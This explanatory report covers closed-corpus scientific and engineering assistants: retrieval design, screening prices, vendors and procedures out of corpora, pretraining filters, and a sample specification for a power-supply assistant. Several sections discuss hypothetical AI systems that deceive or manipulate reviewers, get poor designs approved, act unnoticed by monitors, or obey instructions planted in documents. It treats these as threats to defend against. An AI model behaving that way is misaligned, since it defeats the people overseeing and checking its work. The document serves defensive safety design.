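# Closed Literature Collections and Approved Tools for Scientific and Engineering AI Assistants

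## What closed-corpus technical assistants are and why they are built

A closed-corpus technical assistant is an AI system that answers scientific or engineering questions from a fixed or controlled collection of documents, the *closed corpus*, and can search no other text. Some assistants can also run software, such as a simulator that computes how a structure bends, or query a *parts database*, a catalogue of components or materials with their technical data. The builder writes an *allowlist* of permitted sources and tools, and the system blocks all others. The assistant therefore has no access to the *open web*, meaning unrestricted search and page reading on the public internet.

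Most builders close the corpus for ordinary reasons such as confidentiality. A less common reason, from writing on AI safety, is that people might get good technical help from a system that cannot look up how markets, firms and authorities work. Such a system would lack *institutional facts*, meaning prices, vendors, regulations, procedures and the people who run them. A *restricted fact* is an institutional fact that the people in charge of a deployment have decided to keep out of it. Technical documents contain many such facts, so closing the corpus is not enough to keep them out.

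### One question, from query to answer

Suppose an engineer asks whether a 6061-T6 aluminium bracket, 80 mm long, 30 mm wide and 6 mm thick, will hold 200 N at its tip at 150 °C. The assistant writes its answer using a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of existing text. Without search or tools, the model would answer *closed-book*, from its training alone. It might well be right, but the engineer could not tell where its figure for the alloy's strength came from.

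The assistant therefore looks things up in documents that the builder prepares before any question arrives. The builder cuts the documents into passages, and a smaller model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Passage sizes vary a lot. Jat, Ghosh and Suresh (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering over Scientific Literature for the Electron-Ion Collider*, used fragments of 120 or 180 characters, a line or two of print. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, used blocks of 250 words.

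The system may rewrite or add to the engineer's question before searching. In *chATLAS* (2026), an assistant for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, a small language model first corrects the spelling and fills in references to earlier parts of the conversation. *Agentic hybrid RAG for evidence-grounded muon collider analysis* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model generates up to five extra queries for a hard question. For the bracket, one query might concern the alloy's strength at operating temperature and another its slow deformation under load. Anyone testing what the corpus reveals has to account for searches that no user typed.

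*Retrieval* means searching the collection and placing the passages found in front of the language model before it answers. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, which suits exact names like "6061-T6". Embedding search compares meanings and so copes with paraphrase. Mallampalli and Dasu (2026), in *MITRA*, measured how much this matters for physicists at CERN's CMS experiment, who may ask for a "transverse momentum requirement" where the document has "$p_T$ cut". On paraphrased questions of that sort, keyword search put a relevant passage first 13% of the time, and their embedding search, with a second ranking step, 75%. (Those percentages would fit a set of only eight questions, so they are a rough guide.)

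Jiang and colleagues run both searches and merge the rankings. Each passage $c$ gets the score

$$S(c)=\frac{w_d}{60+r_d(c)}+\frac{w_s}{60+r_s(c)}$$

where $r_d(c)$ is its place in the embedding ranking and $r_s(c)$ its place in the keyword ranking. The weights add up to 1, and the default is 0.9 for embeddings and 0.1 for keywords. Say that a handbook passage on tensile properties at high temperature comes 1st by meaning and 30th by keyword, while a distributor's catalogue page with "6061-T6" on every line comes 12th by meaning and 1st by keyword. The handbook wins, 0.0159 to 0.0141. With equal weights the catalogue wins, 0.0151 to 0.0138. A builder would normally tune these weights for accuracy, but they also affect how often a page with prices on it reaches the model.

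A slower model may then read the question together with each candidate fragment and rank the candidates again. The highest-ranked fragments go to the language model, and the system of Jat and colleagues sends 20. In *chATLAS*, the whole parent document goes along with every fragment that the embedding search finds. If a builder of such a system deletes a price from the searchable fragments but leaves it in the stored document, the language model can still receive it.

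To compare the strength figure with a stress, the model sends the dimensions and load to the simulator, which returns the stress. A plain cantilever hardly needs a simulator, since its stress is $6FL/bh^2$, about 89 megapascals here. If the engineer then asks for a bolt, the parts database returns its thread, grade and strength, and often its price, stock and supplier in the same record. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines document search with tools in this way, deployed at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step.

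Finally, the model compares the 89 megapascals with the strength in the handbook and writes an answer that cites the passage and the simulator run. If the corpus does not contain what the question needs, the model should decline to guess, and Jiang and colleagues included unanswerable questions in their benchmark to test this. The *coverage of the corpus* is the share of users' questions whose answers it contains. When coverage falls, users get more refusals, or more answers that rely on the model's training.

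In this small example, a restricted fact could reach the assistant through the catalogue page, the rest of a parent document, or the record for the bolt. *Screening* is the removal or redaction of documents, passages or database fields that contain restricted facts. Its *filter recall* is the share of passages with restricted facts that it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless passages that it removes by mistake. If 10,000 passages in a corpus contain restricted facts, a filter recall of 95% leaves 500 of them in. *Leakage* means restricted facts that the assistant can state because its corpus or tools supplied them. Restricted facts that the model learned in training are a separate problem, though the user may not be able to tell which source a fact came from.

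### Existing systems and their builders' motives

MITRA is a prototype for searching the internal analysis notes of the CMS collaboration. It first searches only the abstracts, asks the user to confirm which analysis they mean, and then limits the rest of the conversation to that analysis's documents. All of its components, including the language model, run on the collaboration's own servers. Mallampalli and Dasu wanted cited answers and no per-query fees, but above all they wanted to keep unpublished results within the collaboration.

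Jat and colleagues built a similar on-premises assistant for the Electron-Ion Collider, an accelerator planned for Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Its corpus is 178 articles from the arXiv preprint server, and it traces its answers to the articles that supplied the context. The motives are again privacy, cost and checkable sources. Since all 178 articles are already public, the privacy concern must be about users' questions and any reports the team adds later.

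OpenScholar works on a different scale, with 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues wanted it to give citations that readers can verify. In their tests, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, made up 78–90% of the citations it gave. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar with the University of Washington. Ai2's February 2026 announcement, *Now in Nature*, also lists transparency and reproducibility as aims, and the model, index and data are all public. However, a citation in OpenScholar may not show where a statement came from. At the end of the process, the model looks for claims without a reference and inserts one, so it may have written a sentence from its training and found the source afterwards.

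OpenScholar is only partly closed. The 2024 version searched a stored collection of 45 million papers, but it also queried the Semantic Scholar index and took the top ten results of a commercial web search limited to academic platforms. The stored collection is a *snapshot*, a frozen copy that people can inspect in advance. The index and the web search are *live sources*, whose contents can change between the inspection and the question. Even the snapshot is too large to inspect by hand, unlike a collection of 178 articles.

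None of these teams set out to keep institutional facts from the model, and Sainju and colleagues describe their aim as making the facility's institutional knowledge accessible to staff. By privacy, Mallampalli and Dasu mean keeping the collaboration's information from outside companies, whereas the safety proposal would limit the information that reaches the model. A builder can do either without the other. For example, *chATLAS* searches ATLAS's own documentation but can send the text it finds to outside companies that run the language model. The existing systems are therefore good evidence that the technology works, but no evidence that a closed corpus keeps a model ignorant of prices or procedures. They also provide few examples of a closed corpus combined with approved tools, since MITRA, the Electron-Ion Collider assistant and OpenScholar search documents but do not run simulators.

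### The safety argument

The argument for keeping knowledge of the human world out of technical systems is older than these assistants. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2015) deliberately assumes a bleak situation in which AI systems are already improving other AI systems, their inner workings are opaque, commercial pressure guarantees wide use, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. Drexler proposes separating the ability to learn from the things learned. Developers would first produce a learner with as little content as possible, then teach copies of it one specialty each. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly a system can be written down. Drexler calls the control of what the systems are taught "knowledge metering".

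Drexler argues that metering could work because so much knowledge is contingent, meaning that it depends on how things happened to turn out. His example is vocabulary, which a system cannot guess if it has never encountered any human language. Likewise, a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain a great deal of contingent information, so a system without that information cannot hold the plan.

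His appendix applies this to engineering and describes a system much like a closed-corpus assistant. A "chat-and-sketch bot" talks to the user, and another component turns the conversation into a formal, essentially physical specification. Design generators propose solutions, evaluators test them on a simulation server, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue. The components that do the engineering never receive the conversation. Today's assistants mostly lack that separation, because a single language model processes the user's request, the documents and the simulator's output.

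Kumar and Garrabrant reached a related position in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) because they worried about how people would check a system's work. In their example, engineers are reviewing a city transit network designed by an AI system. If the system knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models the people who will judge it, it may have found a design that gets approved, which is easier to produce than one that works. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, where a higher score is weaker evidence of the student's grasp of the subject. They also fear manipulation, because a good psychological model lets a system predict what its overseers will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant consider modelling humans and manipulating them to be similar enough designs that a bug could turn one into the other.

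In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned this idea into a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal computation) to confirm that it reasons only about such problems. Hubinger does not believe this confinement is enough on its own, because the model could still, while solving technical problems, create another model that is not confined to them.

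Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To deceive its overseers, or to carry out a plan in the world that they would reject, an AI system needs particular facts about people and institutions.
2. Those facts are contingent. Physics and mathematics do not yield them, so somebody has to supply them.
3. The builder controls the supply, through training, documents, tools and tasks.
4. Many valuable technical problems do not require such facts.
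5. So a builder can withhold them and still get valuable technical work from a system that is less able to deceive or to plan against people, and whose designs are easier to trust when they look good.

The conclusion is rightly comparative. Drexler writes that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means.

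The texts support some restrictions better than others. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with psychology and preferences, and a system could learn almost nothing from a price list about how to fool a reviewer. The case for withholding vendors, prices and regulations therefore rests mainly on Drexler's point about plans. Both lines of argument support withholding facts about how an approval procedure runs and who runs it, so a builder who takes the argument seriously should probably care most about those facts.

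The argument also does not fully fit these assistants. Drexler and Hubinger propose limiting what a system learns, and Kumar and Garrabrant likewise have in mind systems that never acquire a model of people. A closed corpus limits only what a finished model can look up, and that model has usually been trained on a large part of the internet. The claim that the builder controls the supply of information therefore holds for recent, local and detailed facts but not for general ones.

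### Inference and competition

A capable system may infer information it was never given. Drexler concedes that, for informal knowledge of the world, how much a system can infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", and that tasks can bring in information about seemingly unrelated matters. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a transit network is for human passengers, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. The bracket task also reveals something about the world, since a request for 6 mm plate suggests that suppliers sell plate in whole-millimetre thicknesses.

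Drexler's reply is partly that some facts are beyond inference, as with vocabulary, and partly that whatever tasks reveal need not accumulate. Operators can start the system from the same saved state for every task, so that it never assembles a picture from a thousand requests. They can also limit it to formal specifications instead of free conversation. (The catalogue in his own sketch is a form of memory, which is one reason he would have it store designs in a compact, generalised form.)

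This seems right for arbitrary facts but rather weak for facts that engineering constrains. A system can't work out a supplier's name or an inspector's telephone number from materials science. But if it knows how people machine titanium, it can tell that a titanium part with a complicated shape is expensive, and it can rank a list of parts by cost without having seen a single price. A builder may be able to keep particular entries out of the system, but the system will still be able to infer the general pattern.

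The other standing objection is that restriction makes an assistant less useful, and so less competitive with rivals' unrestricted systems. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI. Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that modelling humans is the best way to perform well on some tasks, and they note that formal specifications tend to leave out things people care about.

Hubinger argues that purely technical problems may be valuable enough to justify the restriction. Protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, so people who want AI for such gains lose little by the restriction. Drexler argues that the safeguard requires little beyond existing good practice, because machine-learning researchers already separate learning methods from learned content to help with reproducibility and debugging. Builders can recover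 breadth by combining specialized systems, although he warns that safe components can add up to a risky whole.

Hubinger then raises a problem that neither answer solves. A system that must not reason about people cannot help anyone figure out how to make AI systems do what people want. STEM AI could therefore speed up technology that makes powerful AI easier to build, while doing nothing to help make that AI safe.

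The stakes are smaller for a closed-corpus assistant in an engineering office, where engineers can also open an unrestricted assistant in a browser. An engineer who gets half an answer will paste the design into the unrestricted assistant and ask for the rest, manually doing the combining that Drexler warned about. How often that happens depends on how much less useful the restriction makes the closed-corpus assistant, which can be measured.

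*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes something close to the reverse. Its "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and a component that uses those theories to answer questions and attaches probabilities to its answers. It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world, but it could contain a great deal of information about markets, firms and human psychology. One intended use is to judge whether an action proposed by another AI system is dangerous, which it would do badly without information about people. By contrast, a closed-corpus assistant that plans its own sequence of simulator calls has some agency but very little access to institutional facts. A builder could restrict both agency and access to such facts, but a system that meets one restriction may fail the other completely.

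## Deciding which facts the restriction must keep out

A builder who asks for "technical content only" hasn't specified which facts to delete. A capacitor's datasheet, for example, gives the capacitance, the voltage rating and the expected life at 105 °C, but usually also the manufacturer's name, a part number, safety approvals and the number of parts in a reel. Two screeners could both follow the instruction, with one deleting the approvals because they concern regulation and the other keeping them because a capacitor without them shouldn't be connected across the mains.

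*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post by Mateusz written at the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a better starting form. For each proposed system, it lists the domain, the risks, the safety measures, the capabilities the system needs and those it must lack. One example, a laboratory assistant that looks for drug candidates, must understand the literature and design experiments, and must lack good models of human psychology and social dynamics. But the same entry requires competent web browsing, which would give the assistant any amount of text on those subjects. A list of facts would expose that contradiction sooner than a list of capabilities, because a person can search a source for a fact.

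Mateusz also points out that a system's effects depend on its model, search, tools and monitoring together. A specification for the corpus alone would leave out the parts database and everything the model learned in training.

### Three concerns

A builder first has to decide what the restriction is for, because different concerns call for different deletions. The builder might worry about a user with a harmful project, a system that itself pursues unwanted ends, or documents that carry planted instructions.

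To hinder a harmful user, the restriction must keep out facts the user can't get elsewhere. Anyone can find a distributor's price online in a minute, so deleting it from the corpus achieves very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of how to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that a model with a search tool probably adds little for an attacker who could use the same tool directly. Against misuse, the builder should mainly remove hazardous science, which a filter for prices and vendors would leave in place. A few obscure institutional facts also matter, such as which suppliers never check their customers. The builder can also vary access by user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could open databases of dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, to trusted users only.

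The safety argument described earlier concerns a system with unwanted goals. The risk depends on what the system can find out, so what the user can look up in a browser doesn't matter here. The corpus should exclude facts that would help the system get a bad design approved or act unnoticed, such as who reviews designs, what they check and how the operators monitor the assistant. It may also need to exclude text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models pick up bad behaviour from reading about badly behaved AI. Its filter for general discussion of AI and for sinister machines flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. An engineering corpus contains far less of this text, so excluding it should remove little useful material.

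A planted instruction is text that somebody wrote to steer the assistant, such as a command in white type to recommend a particular component. Language models do not reliably separate text to read from instructions to follow. A document's subject does not show whether it contains a planted instruction, since a preprint on transformer cores can contain one and a price list from a known distributor is probably clean. Guarding against planted instructions requires documents of known origin, a record of who added each one, and no way for outsiders to edit them.

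Requiring documents to have a clear origin conflicts with keeping institutional facts out. Documents with the clearest origin tend to come from manufacturers, standards bodies and authorities, and these documents are full of such facts. The record of origin is itself a list of organisations and people. A builder can keep that record in a log that auditors and users read and the model does not, but the model then cannot judge one publisher against another.

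Ignorance may also make it harder for the model to refuse harmful requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiments, however, models filtered to remove medical knowledge learned to refuse medical requests better than unfiltered models did. That is encouraging, but a model can recognise a medical question by its vocabulary, whereas an order split into small lots to avoid a customs check looks like any other order to a model that has never heard of the check. A builder who worries about both misuse and unwanted ends could use a separate, fully informed model to vet requests and give that model no design work.

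### Classes of institutional facts

For each class, the builder should ask what someone could do with the facts and what technical work would suffer without them.

| Class | Real-world action it helps | Technical work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices | Budgeting a purchase; finding the cheapest route to a goal | Choosing between designs that perform equally well, for which relative cost is usually enough |
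| Named vendors and how to order | Buying parts or services, including from careless sellers | Identifying an exact part or a replacement for it; design work does not need the ordering steps |
| Technical requirements in regulations (a stress limit) | Making a product that is lawful to sell; little else | Nearly all design of regulated products |
| Procedural content of regulations (who approves what, above which threshold) | Getting a design through review, or keeping it just too small to trigger one | Planning certification; very little calculation |
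| Organisations and staff | Contacting, persuading or impersonating a particular person | Judging a source; asking an author about a measurement |
| Transport and supply | Moving goods; exploiting a shortage | Designing packaging; choosing parts that will stay available |

Regulatory documents often mix technical and procedural content, sometimes in the same clause. A threshold can be treated as technical if it changes what the product must do, and procedural if it changes who reviews the product. For example, the international standard on harmonic currents, IEC 61000-3-2, sets no limits for most equipment rated at 75 watts or less. A power-supply designer needs that figure because above it the circuit may need an extra stage to smooth the current it draws from the mains. A company rule that only designs above 100 watts go to an outside laboratory is procedural. When a threshold is both technical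 and procedural, the user can give the assistant the number as a design constraint and leave out the reason.

If the concern is a system with unwanted goals, facts about approval and staff matter more than prices and vendor names, but they are harder to find because they appear in ordinary sentences with few distinctive markers. Builders will be tempted to spend most of their effort on prices and vendor names, which are the easiest to find because they can search for currency signs and company names.

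### What the model already knows

Deleting documents from the corpus does not remove what an ordinary model learned in training, such as the names of the big electronics distributors, the rough price of a microcontroller and the general process of product certification.

That leaves mainly recent, local and obscure facts for a closed corpus to withhold. Recent facts postdate the training data, and local ones (a firm's sign-off rules, its compliance manager's name) may never have been public. Obscure facts probably appeared rarely in training, and *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that models recall such facts less well, though larger models recall facts better. A builder who upgrades to a larger or newer model may therefore weaken the restriction without changing the corpus.

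The alternative is a model that never learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they checked every document against a list of biothreat-related terms. The stricter version of their filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining set. In a looser version, used for the last stage of training, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. On questions where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills.

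O'Brien and colleagues also gave the filtered models 1,000 new questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when retrieval supplies it, so even a perfectly filtered model would need a corpus that leaves out the restricted facts. The result also suggests that filtering need not impair a model's ability to use retrieved text.

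Later work has made the removal finer and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens rather than whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done. They either left the medical words visible but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. With blanking, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. The factor for document filtering was about 30. Token filtering looks like the better fit for institutional facts, which are usually scattered through documents about something else. Models can also learn more from such scattered text than one would expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from odd phrases in English documents.

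Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by training the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) made knowledge removable by adding small modules to the network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from a domain always updated that domain's module but only sometimes updated the shared parts of the network. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its domain. A builder could in principle train an "institutions" module the same way and leave it off for design work, but someone would first have to label the institutional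 text, which is much less distinct than virology text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Institutional facts are broad, but they don't form a domain with its own journals.

### Has anyone filtered institutional facts?

Apparently nobody has published a model with prices, vendors and procedures removed for safety reasons, but several projects have removed related kinds of facts for other reasons.

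In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, hoping that the model would rely on supplied evidence instead of memory. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8 without supplied text, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary model of the same size. When both received the relevant text, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary model (49.8 against 46.8).

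The fall in recall is less impressive than it looks, because part of it would presumably occur with an ordinary model too. The system masks names in the questions as well, and no model could identify PERSON184's birthplace. The software also missed 10–13% of names, and the researchers deliberately kept numbers and dates. A model trained this way could still learn costs and approval procedures without learning whose they were.

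Feldman and colleagues moved facts out of the model and into an editable knowledge base. They marked each factual phrase in the training text and did not train the model to predict it. The finished model emits a marker where a fact belongs, and the system inserts the nearest entry. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes an earlier version that stored each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, which would suit a supplier and its telephone number. In either design, a builder could delete the entries about vendors.

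A model can still recall facts after its knowledge base is switched off. Without the knowledge base, the 360-million-parameter model of Feldman and colleagues fell from 21.2 to 0.7 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but even an ordinary model of that size scores only 0.3. On T-REx, which tests whether a model can complete factual statements, it still scored 27.4, more than half of the ordinary model's 46.3.

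Some developers remove personal data for privacy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information from all pretraining text. That covers a small part of the "organisations and staff" class, though an official's name on a public website may well not count as sensitive.

Historical models exclude much more, since a model trained only on old text should contain no information about modern institutions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. To keep later facts out, they had to remove library stamps, web addresses, editors' credits and title-page lines with prices and publishers' addresses. They report that a similar model with a 1930 cutoff could name the US president of 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a model trained on Chinese text from before 1424,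 whose developer later found eighteenth-century editorial matter in 19% of the documents. If a cutoff date is this hard to enforce, a boundary between technical and institutional content will be harder to enforce.

The 1913 model was also much less capable. It scored 43.3% on easy school science questions, against 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Part of that gap comes from having less text and from errors in scanning old books. Even with more text and better scans, a model that had never read about transistors would not be able to design a modern power supply.

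So a builder today has to use an ordinary model and claim only what the corpus and tools can deliver.

### A specification for a power-supply assistant

Suppose a maker of laboratory instruments wants an assistant that designs mains power supplies of up to 300 watts. The engineers have web browsers and the product is harmless, so the firm does not try to guard against misuse. It wants to keep out planted instructions and facts that would help the assistant get a poor design past review or act outside its task. The specification covers the model, corpus, parts database, simulators and any stored memory. Users may type what they like, but the system discards their text after each session.

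The assistant has to choose a circuit, design the transformer, select components, calculate losses and temperatures, and check the result against technical limits.

*Forbidden* facts are those that the corpus and tools must not supply:

- the approval process, including who signs off, which changes trigger a new review and which results reviewers take on trust;
- names, roles and contact details of staff, test laboratories and officials;
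- how the firm monitors and tests the assistant;
- ordering steps, customer accounts, delivery terms and shipping routes;
- current prices and stock levels.

*Tolerated* facts are institutional, but the work needs them or removing them would be futile:

- technical limits from standards, such as the minimum distance across insulation between mains and output, together with the standard's number and edition so that an engineer can check them;
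- manufacturers' names and part numbers on datasheets;
- a cost band (low, medium or high) and a yes-or-no availability flag, in place of price and stock;
- whatever general knowledge the model has from training.

The firm then sets pass and fail criteria before anyone builds the corpus. The numbers here are examples.

1. *Approval, staff and monitoring.* The firm writes 300 open questions that the model cannot answer closed-book. The assistant fails if it answers any of them correctly with its corpus and tools.
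2. *Prices, stock, ordering and transport.* On another 300 such questions, it fails with more than six correct answers. An old price in an application note does little harm.
3. *Prior knowledge.* If the model can state a forbidden fact closed-book, the firm changes the model or stops claiming to withhold that fact.
4. *Technical limits.* The assistant must state all 60 limits on the firm's list correctly.
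5. *Usefulness.* It must complete at least 90% of the design tasks that the same model completes with unrestricted access.
6. *Planted instructions.* Every document has a recorded origin, and the assistant fails if it obeys any of 100 harmless test instructions that the firm hides in copies of the documents.

If the assistant answers none of 300 questions correctly, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the leakage rate is below about 1% for questions like those in the test. An assistant that could answer 1% of such questions would have only about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of missing all 300, assuming independent tries. With 50 questions, the same result would only support a rate below about 6%. The fourth criterion stops the firm from passing the first by discarding whole standards.

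Two requests show the difference between facts the assistant may use and facts the restriction keeps out. An engineer asks whether cutting a design from 80 watts to 74 would make it simpler. The assistant may answer that the cut could remove the need for the current-smoothing stage and move the design to a lower cost band. The engineer then asks whether swapping the transformer would mean a new safety review. The assistant should reply that it does not have that information and refer the engineer to the compliance department. Sometimes the assistant will already have designed the swap by the time the engineer learns from compliance that it was not worth making.

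## Where prices, vendors and regulations appear in technical documents

Nearly every kind of document the power-supply firm might collect contains something on its forbidden list. How hard a fact is to remove depends largely on where it appears. Author names and funding notes appear in fixed places in a research paper, so a short program can strip them. A supplier's name in the middle of a sentence about an experiment is harder to remove, and sometimes the sentence is of little use without it.

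### Research papers

A paper lists affiliations, e-mail addresses, funding, acknowledgements and competing interests outside its main text, but its methods section mixes institutional facts with the science.

*PcMSP* (Yang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2022) reproduces part of a methods paragraph from an open-access paper on the magnetic oxide Sr₂CoO₄. The experimenters mixed strontium peroxide and cobalt in a 2:1 ratio, sealed the mixture in a gold capsule, and heated it under high pressure. They checked the crystal structure by X-ray diffraction on a Rigaku instrument, at a wavelength of 1.54184 Å. All of this is chemistry or physics except the instrument's make and model. A reader could repeat the measurement on another maker's machine, as long as the text still gave the wavelength.

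Methods sections in biology are harder to clean. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* (Menke, Roelandse and colleagues, 2020) gives real sentences as examples of good reporting. The table shows phrases from four of them alongside the one from the oxide paper.

| Words in the methods section | Institutional fact | What deletion costs |
|---|---|---|
| "Rigaku" | Maker of an X-ray instrument | Almost nothing |
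| "ATCC, number TIB-67" | Supplier and catalogue number of a mouse cell line | Some certainty about which cells the experimenters grew, although the line's own name remains |
| "Abcam, ab37144" | Supplier and catalogue number of an antibody | Possibly the antibody's identity, although its clone name remains |
| "a gift from Feng Zhang" | A named scientist who supplies a piece of DNA | Nothing, if the DNA's own name stays |
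| "University of Pennsylvania" | The institution whose committee approved the animal experiments | Nothing for anyone repeating the experiment |

### How often papers name suppliers

The best measurements come from biology, because biologists worry that nobody can repeat an experiment without knowing which antibody it used. Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target, and laboratories buy them from large catalogues. In *On the reproducibility of science* (Vasilevsky, Brush and colleagues, 2013), curators tried to identify 1,703 antibodies, cell lines, organisms and other resources in 238 papers, and succeeded for 54%. The abstract gives 54% as the share they could *not* identify, but the counts in the results support 54% as the share they could. Only 27% of the antibodies had a catalogue number.

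Papers may name vendors more often than those figures suggest, because the curators were testing whether a reader could identify the exact product, which is a much stricter test than whether the paper names a seller. Journals that ask for any product details usually ask for the manufacturer's name and location.

*Blind spots on western blots* (Kroon, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) counted supplier names in 551 neuroscience and cell-biology papers that used western blotting, a way of detecting proteins with antibodies. Two reviewers read each paper. They found that 95% of the papers named a supplier for at least one primary antibody, the kind that binds to the protein of interest. At least one catalogue number appeared in 68% of the neuroscience papers and 80% of the cell-biology papers. A builder who dropped every paper that named a supplier would keep at most about 28 of the 551, so screening,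 at least in this field, has to work on passages or phrases rather than whole papers.

Papers also include more purchasing detail than they used to, which helps other scientists repeat experiments and lets an assistant find where to buy the materials. Menke and colleagues ran text-mining software over the methods sections of 1.58 million open-access articles. The share of antibodies that the software judged identifiable rose from 11.6% in 1997 to 43.3% in 2019. At the journal *Cell*, which introduced a standard table of research materials, the share rose from 11.1% in 2014 to 96.7% in 2019. *Reporting research antibody use* (Helsby, Fenn and Chalmers, 2013) proposed a model sentence giving the company and catalogue number, and two journals added the proposal to their instructions.

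Some papers now give a research resource identifier, a registry number for an antibody, cell line or other resource. Anyone with access to the registry can use the number to look up the seller, but a closed-corpus assistant doesn't have that access. A builder could therefore replace the vendor's name with the number with little loss.

Approval statements are also common. Menke and colleagues found statements of approval by an animal-research committee in 51,312 of 208,963 papers from 2018, about a quarter. These statements normally name the committee but not what it checks, so they reveal much less than the sign-off rules the power-supply firm wants to withhold.

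There are fewer counts outside biology. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled synthesis paragraphs from 305 materials-science papers, using the label "Brand" for a manufacturer or source laboratory. In the 31 paragraphs set aside for testing, 21 of 1,483 labelled phrases were brands, or about two for every three paragraphs. The true rate must be higher, because they left out the sentences about measurement, where instrument makers like Rigaku appear. *SoMeSci* (Schindler and Dietze, 2021) catalogues 3,756 mentions of software in 1,367 biomedical articles, nearly three per article, and records the developer separately. For commercial software, the program's name alone often identifies the vendor.

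Internal records, such as laboratory notebooks that a firm adds to the corpus, probably contain more supplier names than any of these papers. Vasilevsky and colleagues could identify 44% of one neuroscience laboratory's antibodies and 47% of its organisms from its papers, but all of them from its own notes. The comparison covered only 9 antibodies and 17 organisms, but the result is plausible because people who reorder materials have to record where they came from.

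None of these studies counted prices or covered patents, datasheets, standards or cost studies. A builder can estimate the share of passages in a corpus that contain prices by reading a random sample. If 40 of 400 sampled passages contain prices, the share in the whole corpus is probably between 7% and 13%.

### Patents, datasheets and safety data sheets

The front page of a US patent lists the inventors, the owner, the law firm and the examiner. The description that follows contains worked examples, which often name suppliers just as a methods section does. The claims come at the end and define what the owner can stop others from making. A builder can delete the front page with almost no loss, but should think harder before deleting the claims, because they are precise technical descriptions as well as legal text.

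Part numbers in a datasheet's ordering table often contain engineering information, even though the table looks like sales material. In LM2596S-5.0, the part number of a common voltage regulator, "5.0" is the output voltage and "S" indicates a surface-mount package. If a filter removes the table, the assistant may be unable to identify which versions exist. Filtering can cause a similar problem in application notes, in which manufacturers explain how to design with their parts. These notes often end with a component list, where a line might give the inductor value and current rating that the designer needs, along with the maker and part number.

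Safety data sheets have the most regular layout of any document in this group. Under the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System, each sheet has the same 16 sections in the same order. Suppose the firm's workshop cleans metal parts with acetone, and the firm adds an acetone sheet to the corpus:

- Section 1 gives the supplier's name, address and emergency telephone number.
- Section 8 gives exposure limits for people who work with acetone, and the protective equipment they need.
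- Section 9 gives physical properties, such as the boiling point of 56 °C.
- Section 10 describes stability and the materials that react with acetone.
- Section 14 covers transport. Acetone is UN 1090, a class 3 flammable liquid in packing group II.
- Section 15 lists regulations. On a European sheet these may include the duty of sellers to report suspicious purchases.

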